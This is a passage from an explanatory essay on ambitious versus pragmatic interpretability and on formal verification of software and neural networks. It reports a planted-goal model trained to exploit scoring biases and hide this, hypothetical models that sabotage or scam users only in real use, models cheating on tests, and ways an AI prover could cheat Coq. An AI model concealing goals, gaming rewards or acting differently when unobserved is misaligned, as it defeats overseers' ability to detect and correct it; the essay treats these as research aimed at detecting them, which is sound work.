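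The smallest network that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has two neurons and ten weights. A perfect version is easy to build by hand. After reading both numbers, one neuron holds *y* − *x* if that is positive, the other holds *x* − *y* if that is positive, and whichever is active determines the answer. The trained network does nearly the same, but in some cases it gives *x* and *y* weights that differ by about one part in 2,000 where they should be equal. ARC used this difference to calculate that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

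ARC uses calculations like this to define full understanding. It adds up the surprise in an explanation, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. For the ten-weight network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits. Four comparisons added one bit each, and two near-equalities added about 11 bits each, for a total of around 40. The explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Forty bits plausibly meets that standard, since training probably had to produce those near-equalities to make the network so accurate.

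ARC more or less meets the same standard for a network of 32 weights, but has not met it for one with 432. The second network reads ten numbers using 16 neurons and gets 95.3% of its answers right. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others find the largest number with one particular entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that scores 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections for the same approach, and small approximations add up. Readers who took up the challenge soon described what more of the neurons do, but ARC wanted someone to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights.

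ARC also has an easier target, which is to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, as precisely as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider even this a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network.

Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC thinks that fully understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. This is reasonable but uncertain, because a small network may be harder to understand than a large one if it has less room to keep different functions apart. In the weight-sparse experiments, models with more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and performed better. ARC's standard is also much stricter than the one Gao's team used. For the quotation circuit to meet it, someone would have to derive from the weights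 how often the model closes quotations correctly.

### Reading what a model could say

The most important result of 2026 so far came from Anthropic in July. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that is in a form the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause and effect. If the activity at one layer changed slightly, how would that change the activity at the final layer, for the current word and for later ones? The answer depends on the text, so the researchers average it over 1,000 texts:

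*J* = average of ∂(activity at the final layer) ÷ ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by *J* and then applying the model's last step, which turns final activity into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words. The layer's activity tends to make the model say these words sooner or later, even if it doesn't say them this time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as an example. Partway through the network, the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so four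 different calculations must have used the same pattern.

The patterns the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and represent a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

The lens also detected goals that researchers had planted. Researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on the list at the start of the model's answers, even for questions unrelated to those biases. They never appeared for a comparison model without the planted goal.

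Nanda, whose own team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, found the central scientific claim convincing. He contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses, and replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to be moderately useful in audits, mainly for suggesting hypotheses. But he expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important, which he thinks basically no existing interpretability technique could do.

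Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their lens. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It produces an unordered collection of concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider" and "legs" might both appear without what connects them. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists. They also can't predict whether a given calculation will pass through this part of the network, so deception could occur in the other nine-tenths of the activity without showing up.

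The result is hard to assign to either camp. It is the kind of general discovery about how language models work that ambitious researchers hope for, but the tool is approximate, needs few resources, and ignores most of what the network does.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. One reason was disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. The essay names several obstacles. Superposition can spread a concept across layers as well as neurons. The error in learned dictionaries persists. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts can compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2, so disabling a part doesn't cleanly reveal what it was doing. Models designed to be interpretable show no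 signs of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

The behaviours that matter have also become harder to study. Modern systems write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and respond to the results. A circuit that explains how a model predicts one word covers only a tiny step in this process, and the model picks each word partly at random.

Meanwhile, the alternatives to ambitious interpretability have improved. Current models show signs of recognising tests, cheating on tasks and deceiving people, so researchers can study these problems directly. They can also plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a method finds it. Several useful results, including the Sonnet 4.5 audit, needed only a partial understanding of the model.

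Timing also played a part. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It considers artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it particularly values work that helps by then.

The remaining reason is that progress was hard to measure. After its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders, the team felt it had learned little about whether they could make a model's activity interpretable, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. It learned far more from proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the real goal. It wants to judge ambitious work by such tasks too.

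Only some of these reasons concern tractability. The persistent error, self-repair and the inefficiency of interpretable models suggest that full understanding is difficult. The new opportunities would make other work more attractive even if ambitious interpretability were going quite well. Nanda's team now considers the promise of its new approach the strongest argument for the change, so the case depends less on the failures of reverse-engineering than readers might assume.

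### Gao's reply

Gao's essay disputes the assessment of progress. It argues that circuits have become simpler since 2022 and have passed stricter tests of faithfulness, and that researchers can still turn to far more demanding tests, such as causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activity inside the network with activity from other inputs that, according to their explanation, should not affect the model's performance. If the explanation has missed something that matters, performance drops.

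On the strictest measures that Gao and colleagues can think of, every existing technique scores zero. This doesn't discourage Gao, because it means the field still has ways to measure progress. Researchers can improve on less strict measures and move to stricter ones as they succeed. He compares this to research on AI capabilities, which has advanced very quickly even though nobody has a precise definition of general intelligence. He thinks the obstacle is partly social, since few researchers want to publish a result that is more rigorous than an earlier one but looks no more impressive.

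One weakness of this argument is that a measure on which everything scores zero can't show which of two techniques is better. For now researchers have to rely on the weaker measures, which can mislead, as the 87% test could have done in 2022. Google DeepMind's team had the same problem with sparse autoencoders, when it made steady progress on a number whose meaning was unclear. Gao's measures seem better than that one, because a circuit that passes a strict test lets a researcher predict what will happen when someone alters the model, and the bracket counter shows that such predictions can come true. It is less clear what it means for a circuit to be partway to passing.

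### What each side should expect to see

If Google DeepMind's team is right, learned dictionaries will still have substantial error, and interpretable models will remain too expensive to matter for the largest systems. Simple tools should keep matching or beating elaborate ones at tasks such as exposing a hidden goal, and most useful discoveries should come from partial understanding. The Jacobian lens fits these predictions well.

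If Gao is right, circuits should start to pass causal scrubbing, and randomly chosen parts of a sparse model should become about as easy to explain as the parts in published circuits. He thinks researchers could then make an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The July 2026 work on individual weights is a small step towards these milestones. AlgZoo suggests that a lot of work may remain, at least by ARC's standard.

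An interpretable GPT-1 would confirm Gao's prediction but would not settle the disagreement on its own, because Nanda's team would still ask what practical task it had helped with. The team would have more reason to reconsider if researchers used a sparse model and bridges to find a hidden goal in an ordinary model after simpler methods had missed it. Gao's case would look much weaker if, after several more years of serious effort, researchers still couldn't scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

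## Could full understanding of a neural network be impossible?

ARC's difficulty with a network of 432 weights could mean that the explanation is hard to find, or that there is no explanation a person could use. We can't tell which from the record of progress. Showing that full understanding is impossible would take a general argument about networks or about explanation. Critics have made several, and some of them succeed if full understanding is defined strictly enough. The value of the field depends a good deal on whether they also apply under looser definitions.

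### More detail than a mind can hold

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that no mind could hold everything a capable model has absorbed. The commenter takes full understanding to mean that a single person could answer any question about an AI system without delegating it to another system. Someone who read one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to read a billion weights and 32,000 years to read a trillion.

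That definition is too demanding to be interesting. No engineer holds every transistor of a modern processor in mind, but engineers can look up any part they need. The commenter therefore considers a weaker goal, in which the person can spend as long as they like on each question and study only the relevant detail. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model ever gives false medical advice on purpose, and they find a circuit that retrieves medical facts and reports them accurately. Another part of the network might override that circuit whenever a prompt contains some rare phrase. To be certain that nothing overrides it, the researchers have to examine the rest of the network, including all the detail they had set aside.

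This is a good argument against certainty about an ordinary network, but researchers can sometimes rule out interference without understanding everything that might interfere. A guard who watches the only door of a building knows that nobody has left, without knowing what goes on in the rooms. In a weight-sparse model, the main parts of the circuit that closes quotations have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. Researchers might be able to show that no signal through the unexplained connections is ever large enough to change the answer. They would also have to check whatever else feeds into the output, but they could ignore everything further back in the network. Parts of an ordinary network have far more connections, too many to check this way. Gao also mentions gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of the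 network, so that researchers know where a behaviour is. Neither idea helps with a model already trained in the usual way.

Potts discusses a more general version of the argument, in which faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which don't seem to daunt biologists. "Designed" is an overstatement, since developers design the training and the training sets the weights. But researchers do have an advantage over biologists, because they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. Still, biology is a better precedent for partial understanding than for full understanding. Doctors had effective vaccines long before anyone could describe the immune system in detail,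 and nobody has a complete account of a human cell even now.

### The cost of searching

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how much computation it takes to find a circuit. One natural task is to find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's output on its own. Each neuron or attention head added to a network doubles the number of possible sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2<sup>144</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>, possible sets of heads, before counting any neurons.

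Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit-finding tasks are intractable, meaning that unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, every algorithm for them takes impractically long on some networks. Many of the tasks stay intractable even when an approximate answer is good enough. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Proofs are needed because a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A computer can instantly sort a list of 144 names, which has far more possible orders than there are candidate circuits.

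A critic who concludes from these proofs that full understanding is impossible has to assume that understanding a network requires solving such tasks, and that the networks people care about are among the hard cases. Both assumptions are doubtful. Finding the best weights for even a very small network is also intractable in the worst case, yet developers train enormous networks every month. They can do this because they accept good enough weights and the networks they train are not the worst cases. The same could be true of circuits. Gao's team used a search that doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, and the circuits it found were small enough for a person to work through in a day. But nobody has shown that circuits in large ordinary models are typically easy to find, so the worst-case proofs don't settle whether full understanding is possible.

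Understanding also doesn't require the smallest circuit. Someone who finds a circuit of 15 heads where 12 would do has probably learned much the same thing. Adolfi and colleagues show that some more modest tasks are tractable. In one of them, a researcher takes a single input and puts the network's neurons in any order. The output is right with no neurons disabled and wrong with all of them disabled, so there must be a point in the order where disabling every earlier neuron does no harm but disabling one more breaks the output. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining stretch, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons still enabled just before the output breaks are sufficient for that output, and at least one of them is indispensable to the set.

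The circuit may still be large, and a different order could give a different circuit. It also covers only one input. A safety guarantee would require checking that the circuit matches the network on every possible input, which is much harder. Researchers are still pursuing guarantees, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Several explanations for one network

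Even a researcher with unlimited computation might find more than one explanation that passes every test. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because different ways of doing the analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. For example, researchers must decide what counts as the smallest part of a circuit, and they usually assume that each part performs exactly one operation.

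Very small networks that compute logic functions show the problem clearly, because researchers can list every candidate explanation and test them all. Several usually pass. One such function is "exclusive or", which takes two inputs and should answer yes when exactly one of them is on. A simplified network for it might have four neurons between the inputs and the output:

| Input A | Input B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
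|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is ½(Either − Both) + ½(Only A + Only B), and the network answers yes if this is above ½.

One researcher proposes that the network checks whether either input is on and then excludes the case where both are. To test this, she fixes the other two neurons at their average values, as Wang and colleagues did with the heads outside their GPT-2 circuit. "Only A" and "Only B" each average ¼, so together they add a constant ¼ to the output. The output is then ¾ when the answer should be yes and ¼ when it should be no, so the network is right every time. A second researcher proposes that the network checks for A without B or B without A. He fixes "Either" and "Both" at their averages and gets the same numbers. The two circuits share no neurons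 and use different methods, but both pass the test perfectly.

Disabling one circuit at a time resolves this case. The network still gets every answer right with either circuit disabled, so neither is the whole explanation. The network evidently runs two methods in parallel. Gao's team also checked that deleting their circuits made performance collapse, which is one reason to trust those circuits more than the sufficiency test alone would justify.

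Some ambiguities are harmless even though no test can resolve them. For example, a neuron that is active only when both its inputs are active computes "and" if activity means true, but "or" if activity means false. Both descriptions predict the same activity in every case, so it makes no practical difference which one a researcher uses.

The choice between explanations does matter when they agree on the inputs that researchers tested but disagree on others. Suppose a simpler network has only the "Either" and "Both" neurons, and nobody tests it with both inputs on. In the three remaining cases, "Both" is always zero, so fixing it at its average changes nothing. Researchers searching for the smallest circuit will therefore discard it and conclude that the network computes plain "or". But that neuron determines what happens in the untested case. A large model has far more untested cases, and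 a mechanism for misbehaving outside tests would likewise be inactive during testing.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raises the related possibility that researchers could explain a network separately on each of many small regions of its data, but that no single explanation would hold across all of them. The explanations would be quite useful for familiar inputs, but someone faced with a new kind of input would have no way to tell which one applied.

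### Parts that cover for one another

The four-neuron network also shows why self-repair, in which other parts compensate for a disabled one, is a problem. Fixing either pair of neurons at their average values changes none of the answers, so each pair looks unimportant when a researcher tests it alone. The copying heads in GPT-2 almost looked unimportant in the same way.

Negative heads, which lower the score of the answer that other heads support, distort the results in a similar way. Suppose a copying head adds 5 points to the score of the right name, and a negative head responds to the copied name by subtracting 2. Disabling the copying head also removes the negative head's effect, so the score drops by only 3 points even though the copying head was contributing 5.

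Researchers can look for backups by disabling parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a large model has far more heads. Self-repair therefore makes the search problem worse in practice. The commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable says that self-repair and negative heads made them less hopeful about merely robust explanations too.

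None of this makes a network inexplicable. Engineers understand aircraft with duplicate control systems, and the explanation of the GPT-2 circuit includes its backup heads. Researchers can also measure what a part contributes while the network runs normally, which doesn't disturb the other parts. When Gao's team deleted circuits, performance collapsed, which suggests that training can produce models with much less redundancy, though this takes a lot of computation.

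Self-repair is in one respect a bigger problem for partial understanding than for full understanding, because a complete explanation of a model would include its backup mechanisms. Someone who understands only one mechanism for deceiving users, and disables it, can't tell whether a backup will take over. This is less of a problem for a detector that only reads the model's activity, as long as a backup isn't already producing some of the deception in a form the detector misses.

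### Systems with no shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability* compares advanced AI to an ecosystem. It quotes the ecologists Beckage and colleagues, who argue that an ecosystem's future often can't be calculated in advance, the way astronomers calculate the earth's future position, because its species interact in complicated ways and create new conditions for one another. The only way to learn exactly what such a system will do is to let it run, a property called computational irreducibility. According to the essay, an advanced AI acting in the world will plausibly be irreducible for the same reasons. If so, no method, including studying its circuits, will predict its behaviour more efficiently than running it in its real surroundings.

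The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons upwards, as a warning. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project, and the essay attributes its failure to irreducibility. That is hard to establish from one failure, since ignorance about how neurons work would also have been enough to make it fail. The essay also allows that a detailed causal understanding of a large model may be possible in theory, given enough time and computation, so its claim is really that understanding would come too late and require too many resources.

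The strongest reply is that rough predictions can be useful even if exact prediction is hopeless. Ecologists can predict roughly which species a forest will contain, though nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap. One commenter on the essay gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Researchers might similarly find that a model computes whether it is still in a training environment, and that changing the result makes it start scamming people. That would be important to know even if they couldn't predict any sentence the model would write. The essay's author replied that they weren't completely pessimistic about such coarse information, but that safety plans should concentrate on making experiments less dangerous, as high-security laboratories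 do for viruses.

ARC calculated the error rate of its ten-weight network from the weights, with much less work than measuring the rate would have taken. This shows that some trained networks allow shortcuts, though this one is a very easy case. Coarse prediction also has a limit that matters for safety. The temperature of a gas is predictable because it averages over an enormous number of molecules, but a catastrophe could result from a single unusual action, and the average gives little information about that.

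### Explanations that give odds

ARC is betting on nearly the opposite of irreducibility. It conjectures that, for every problem, an estimate derived from the mechanism improves faster with extra computation than the best estimate from running the system and counting the results. The estimates don't have to be certain. In ARC's heuristic explanations, people assume that different parts of a calculation are independent until they find a connection, then revise the explanation.

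Prime numbers show how this works. Whether a given number is prime is a fixed fact, but we can still estimate what fraction of numbers near a billion are prime without testing each one. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two thirds are not divisible by 3, four fifths are not divisible by 5, and so on. Multiplying these fractions for every prime up to the square root of a billion, as if the conditions were independent, gives about 5.4%. The true figure is about 4.8%. The conditions aren't quite independent, and mathematicians can correct the estimate by accounting for how they are related.

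The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI model will do something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that, unlike testing, this approach doesn't require the catastrophe to turn up in a sample. Suppose a model would sabotage its user only if three internal conditions held together, and each holds on one input in a thousand. If they are independent, sabotage happens on one input in a billion. Testing could hardly detect that, but a few thousand inputs would be enough to measure each condition roughly. However, the conditions may not be independent, and the hidden structure that made certainty unattainable can also make a probabilistic estimate badly wrong. If all three conditions reflect the same thing, such as whether the model is in real use, they will occur together, and the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand, a million times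 the estimate.

*Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, gives a reason to think such explanations might exist. When a calculation gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls that gather at one side of the table, people have eventually found out why in essentially every case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the belief that such results have explanations the "no coincidence principle". ARC's director thinks it very likely that the principle extends to neural networks, which on this view differ from other calculations only in complexity. The historical record may be somewhat biased, because mathematicians tend to work on problems that look as if they have an answer, but it is still decent evidence that explanations usually exist.

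Finding these explanations is a separate problem, and the director puts the odds of success at less than even. Mathematicians have explained by hand most of what they discovered by hand. Training discovers much more complicated behaviour automatically, so ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations. A computer could also hold an explanation with billions of steps, far too long for human memory, and use it to calculate a failure rate. Nobody would understand the network in the ordinary sense, though. The commenter on Gao's essay rules out that kind of delegation and asks why work that has given up on certainty should still count as ambitious. It arguably should, because ARC still wants to account for everything in the network that affects the estimate, which pragmatic researchers don't attempt.

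### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The arguments from detail and from worst-case search are strongest against attempts to be certain about everything a large ordinary model could do, and hardly apply to the search for a particular fault. A researcher can find a planted goal without finding the smallest circuit for it or proving that the rest of the network is harmless. Irreducibility also doesn't rule out either kind of work if coarse predictions are enough.

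Silent mechanisms and self-repair are more troubling because they can mislead even researchers with modest aims. A missing test case is enough to produce the discarded neuron example, even in a small network with ample computing power. Pragmatic researchers can partly protect themselves by testing on more varied inputs and checking whether backup mechanisms undo a fix. But they can't treat failure to find a mechanism as strong evidence that none exists.

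The probability of success in Cotton-Barratt's formula is probably close to zero if the goal is for a person to understand a large, ordinarily trained model completely and with certainty. Nothing here implies that it is close to zero for probabilistic explanations, or for models that developers train to be simpler. Slow progress on small networks and the shortage of time are better reasons to doubt that those goals are achievable.

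## What can formal verification prove today, and at what cost?

Formal verification has a longer record of complete successes than ambitious interpretability, but nearly all of them concern ordinary software. Programmers build software from parts whose purposes they can state, so a proof can deal with one part at a time. Nobody has a similar breakdown of a large neural network, so a verifier has to start from the network's arithmetic. Proofs about software recently began to take much less effort to write because of AI systems. Proofs about networks have also improved, but they still cover only fairly small networks and narrow properties.

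### How a computer checks a proof about software

Verifiers often state what code should do in the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before code C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For the last step of the insulin pump's software, C might be "if the dose is above the limit, set it to the limit", and Q would be "the dose is not above the limit". P can be empty, because nothing has to be true beforehand. The proof has two cases. If the dose was above the limit, the code sets it to the limit, and if it wasn't, the code leaves it unchanged, so in both cases Q holds.

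People write longer proofs of this kind in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (now called Rocq). They type in the statement and then a series of commands, called tactics, such as "split into cases" or "simplify". Tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but users don't have to trust them, because a small checker inside the proof assistant tests the basic logical steps that each tactic produces. Users do have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on.

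They also have to read the statement carefully. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker would accept a proof that it does.

### What seL4 and HACMS showed

The best-known software proof concerns seL4, an operating system kernel that controls what memory and devices each program can use. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing, writing and verifying the system took about 25 person-years. Roughly twelve of those went into proving the kernel correct, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries, some of which later projects could reuse.

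That is about 27 lines of proof per line of verified code, and 300 lines of verified code per person-year. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and verifying 30 million lines at that rate would take 100,000 person-years. This helps explain why engineers have mostly limited full proofs to small components that everything else depends on.

There is good evidence that such proofs work. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who tested C compilers, the programs that translate C into machine code, by feeding them randomly generated programs. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, for about six CPU-years. It was the only compiler they tested in which they couldn't find any wrongly translated code. But a proof doesn't protect against errors outside its scope. The original seL4 proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code in C and all 600 lines of assembly,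 and it assumed that the hardware worked.

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, tried these methods on whole vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their tools on a hobbyist quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. A Red Team of professional hackers easily took over the original quadcopter. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on its mission computer into separate compartments. Eighteen months into the programme, the Red Team had six weeks and the full source code but failed to hijack the new version.

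At the end of the programme, the Red Team attacked Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board. DARPA reports that the attack failed and that the pilots couldn't tell the helicopter from an ordinary one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the attackers got in through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

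This is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain a system they can't fully verify, because the compartments limited the damage bad software could do. We can't tell from the trials how much of the improvement came from the proofs, since the researchers also rewrote most of the code and changed its layout. The result is also narrow. HACMS made it much harder for an attacker to take control of the helicopter, but nobody proved that the helicopter wouldn't crash.

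### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, AI systems could prove only a minority of the theorems they attempted. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list eight earlier systems for Coq, which proved between 12% and 48%. Most of those theorems were about programs that do one thing at a time, which are easier to reason about than programs whose parts run at once and share memory. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes a seL4 theorem that human experts prove in three steps. Language models failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages. To make progress, the researchers added a search over possible steps and a set of rules for repairing mistakes.

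In July 2026, Kan and colleagues reported a very different result with a simpler method. They used Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and gave it one lemma (a small theorem used to prove larger ones) at a time. The assistant reads the surrounding file and writes a complete proof. If Coq rejects the proof, the assistant sees which step failed and what remains to be proved, then tries again, up to thirty times. Other software blocks ways of cheating, such as telling Coq to accept an unfinished proof, adding the conclusion as an assumption, or changing the lemma.

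The assistant proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. An expert can take hours or days to prove one of the harder lemmas. The assistant also proved all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of the Rust programming language's standard library, and all 318 theorems in a third collection, of which earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight.

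Kan and colleagues credit their success to letting the model choose its own approach, but they used a much newer model than most of the earlier systems did, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The Iris proofs have been public for years, and the model may have seen some of them in training. The assistant also proved all 72 of the lemmas they tried that nobody had yet translated into a version of Iris for Lean, though the Coq originals existed. The most important limit is that people had already written every lemma. Choosing lemmas that add up to a useful theorem is a large part of an expert's work.

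Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes a case closer to new work. One stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq programs, names every intermediate result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) becomes "let *a* be *g*(*x*), then return *f*(*a*)". The theorem is that if the original program finishes with some value, the rewritten program gives a matching value. One of the people involved had tried to prove this by hand but set it aside because it was too complicated and took too long.

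Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a proof of about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to prove a similar stage. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of the proof but guided the model, reviewed its work and gave it the earlier proof as a template. The model found that part of the template wouldn't work for programs that run forever, and proved a counterexample. The finished theorem therefore covers only programs that stop.

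At that pace, a proof as long as seL4's, at 200,000 lines, would take about 100 days. This is only a rough comparison, because lines in different proofs aren't equally hard and the seL4 team had no template. But even if the estimate is too optimistic by a factor of ten, the work would take less than three years with light supervision, compared with the seL4 team's 25 person-years. Writing proofs clearly takes much less work than it used to, but there is much less evidence that deciding what to prove has become easier.

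Funders have responded to this trend. The British research agency ARIA stopped a plan to fund specialised AI systems for such work because it expected general models to gain the ability anyway, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It decided to build better tools for those models instead. Its leading idea for a first demonstration is a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

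ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train models on these tools. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. A model could still exploit a careless specification, as with the program that returns an empty list.

None of these software proofs requires anyone to understand the AI that wrote them. Proving something about the model itself is a different task.

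### A network small enough to verify by hand

To verify a network, researchers specify a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and try to show that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. Take a network with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, and their sum is the output:

output = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

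Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to bound each term separately. Each difference is between −1 and 1, so each term is between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the requirement, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two terms can't both be positive.

Splitting the problem into cases accounts for that fact. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, the second term is zero and the output is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the requirement holds.

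Both methods are sound, meaning that they never prove anything false. The quick method is incomplete, because it can fail to prove something true. Splitting is complete, but if later layers combine the outputs of *n* units like this one, a verifier may have to check every combination of cases. There can be up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which is more than a billion for thirty units.

The most successful tools start with a better approximation. Each term in the example has the form max(0, *z*), where *z* is between −1 and 1. It is never greater than (*z* + 1)/2, a straight line that meets it at both ends of that range. Replacing both terms with their lines gives

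(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> + 1)/2 = 1

In this unusually convenient network, the inputs cancel, so the tool finds the exact maximum without splitting the problem. But each line is ½ too high when the inputs are equal, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer. If the resulting limit is too loose, the tool uses a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem at one neuron, calculates new limits for each part, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

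Probably no verification method is fast on every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying such properties is NP-hard, which is why the best verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. For networks built from max(0, *z*) neurons, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Here, a solution is an input that breaks the requirement, which can be checked by running the network.

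Verification is difficult because a neural network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to choose which statements are true so that every condition on a list, such as "A or B or not C", holds. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron max(0, C − A − B) equals 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can have one such neuron for each condition and add up the failures, with a few more neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input produces no failures. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

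### What network verifiers can handle

Hard problems can still have many easy cases, and tools have become good at those. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools did on the same tasks and comparable hardware. The tasks included 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 statements each, and four tools solved them all. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line limits with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

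| Network | Weights | What the tool tries to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with a learned safety check | 1,000–4,000 | The check is valid in every state within set limits | 6 proved, 6 disproved |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
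| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all of the pixels | 18 proved |

Progress has been greatest on the collision-avoidance tasks. When researchers first tried them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task, though on better hardware.

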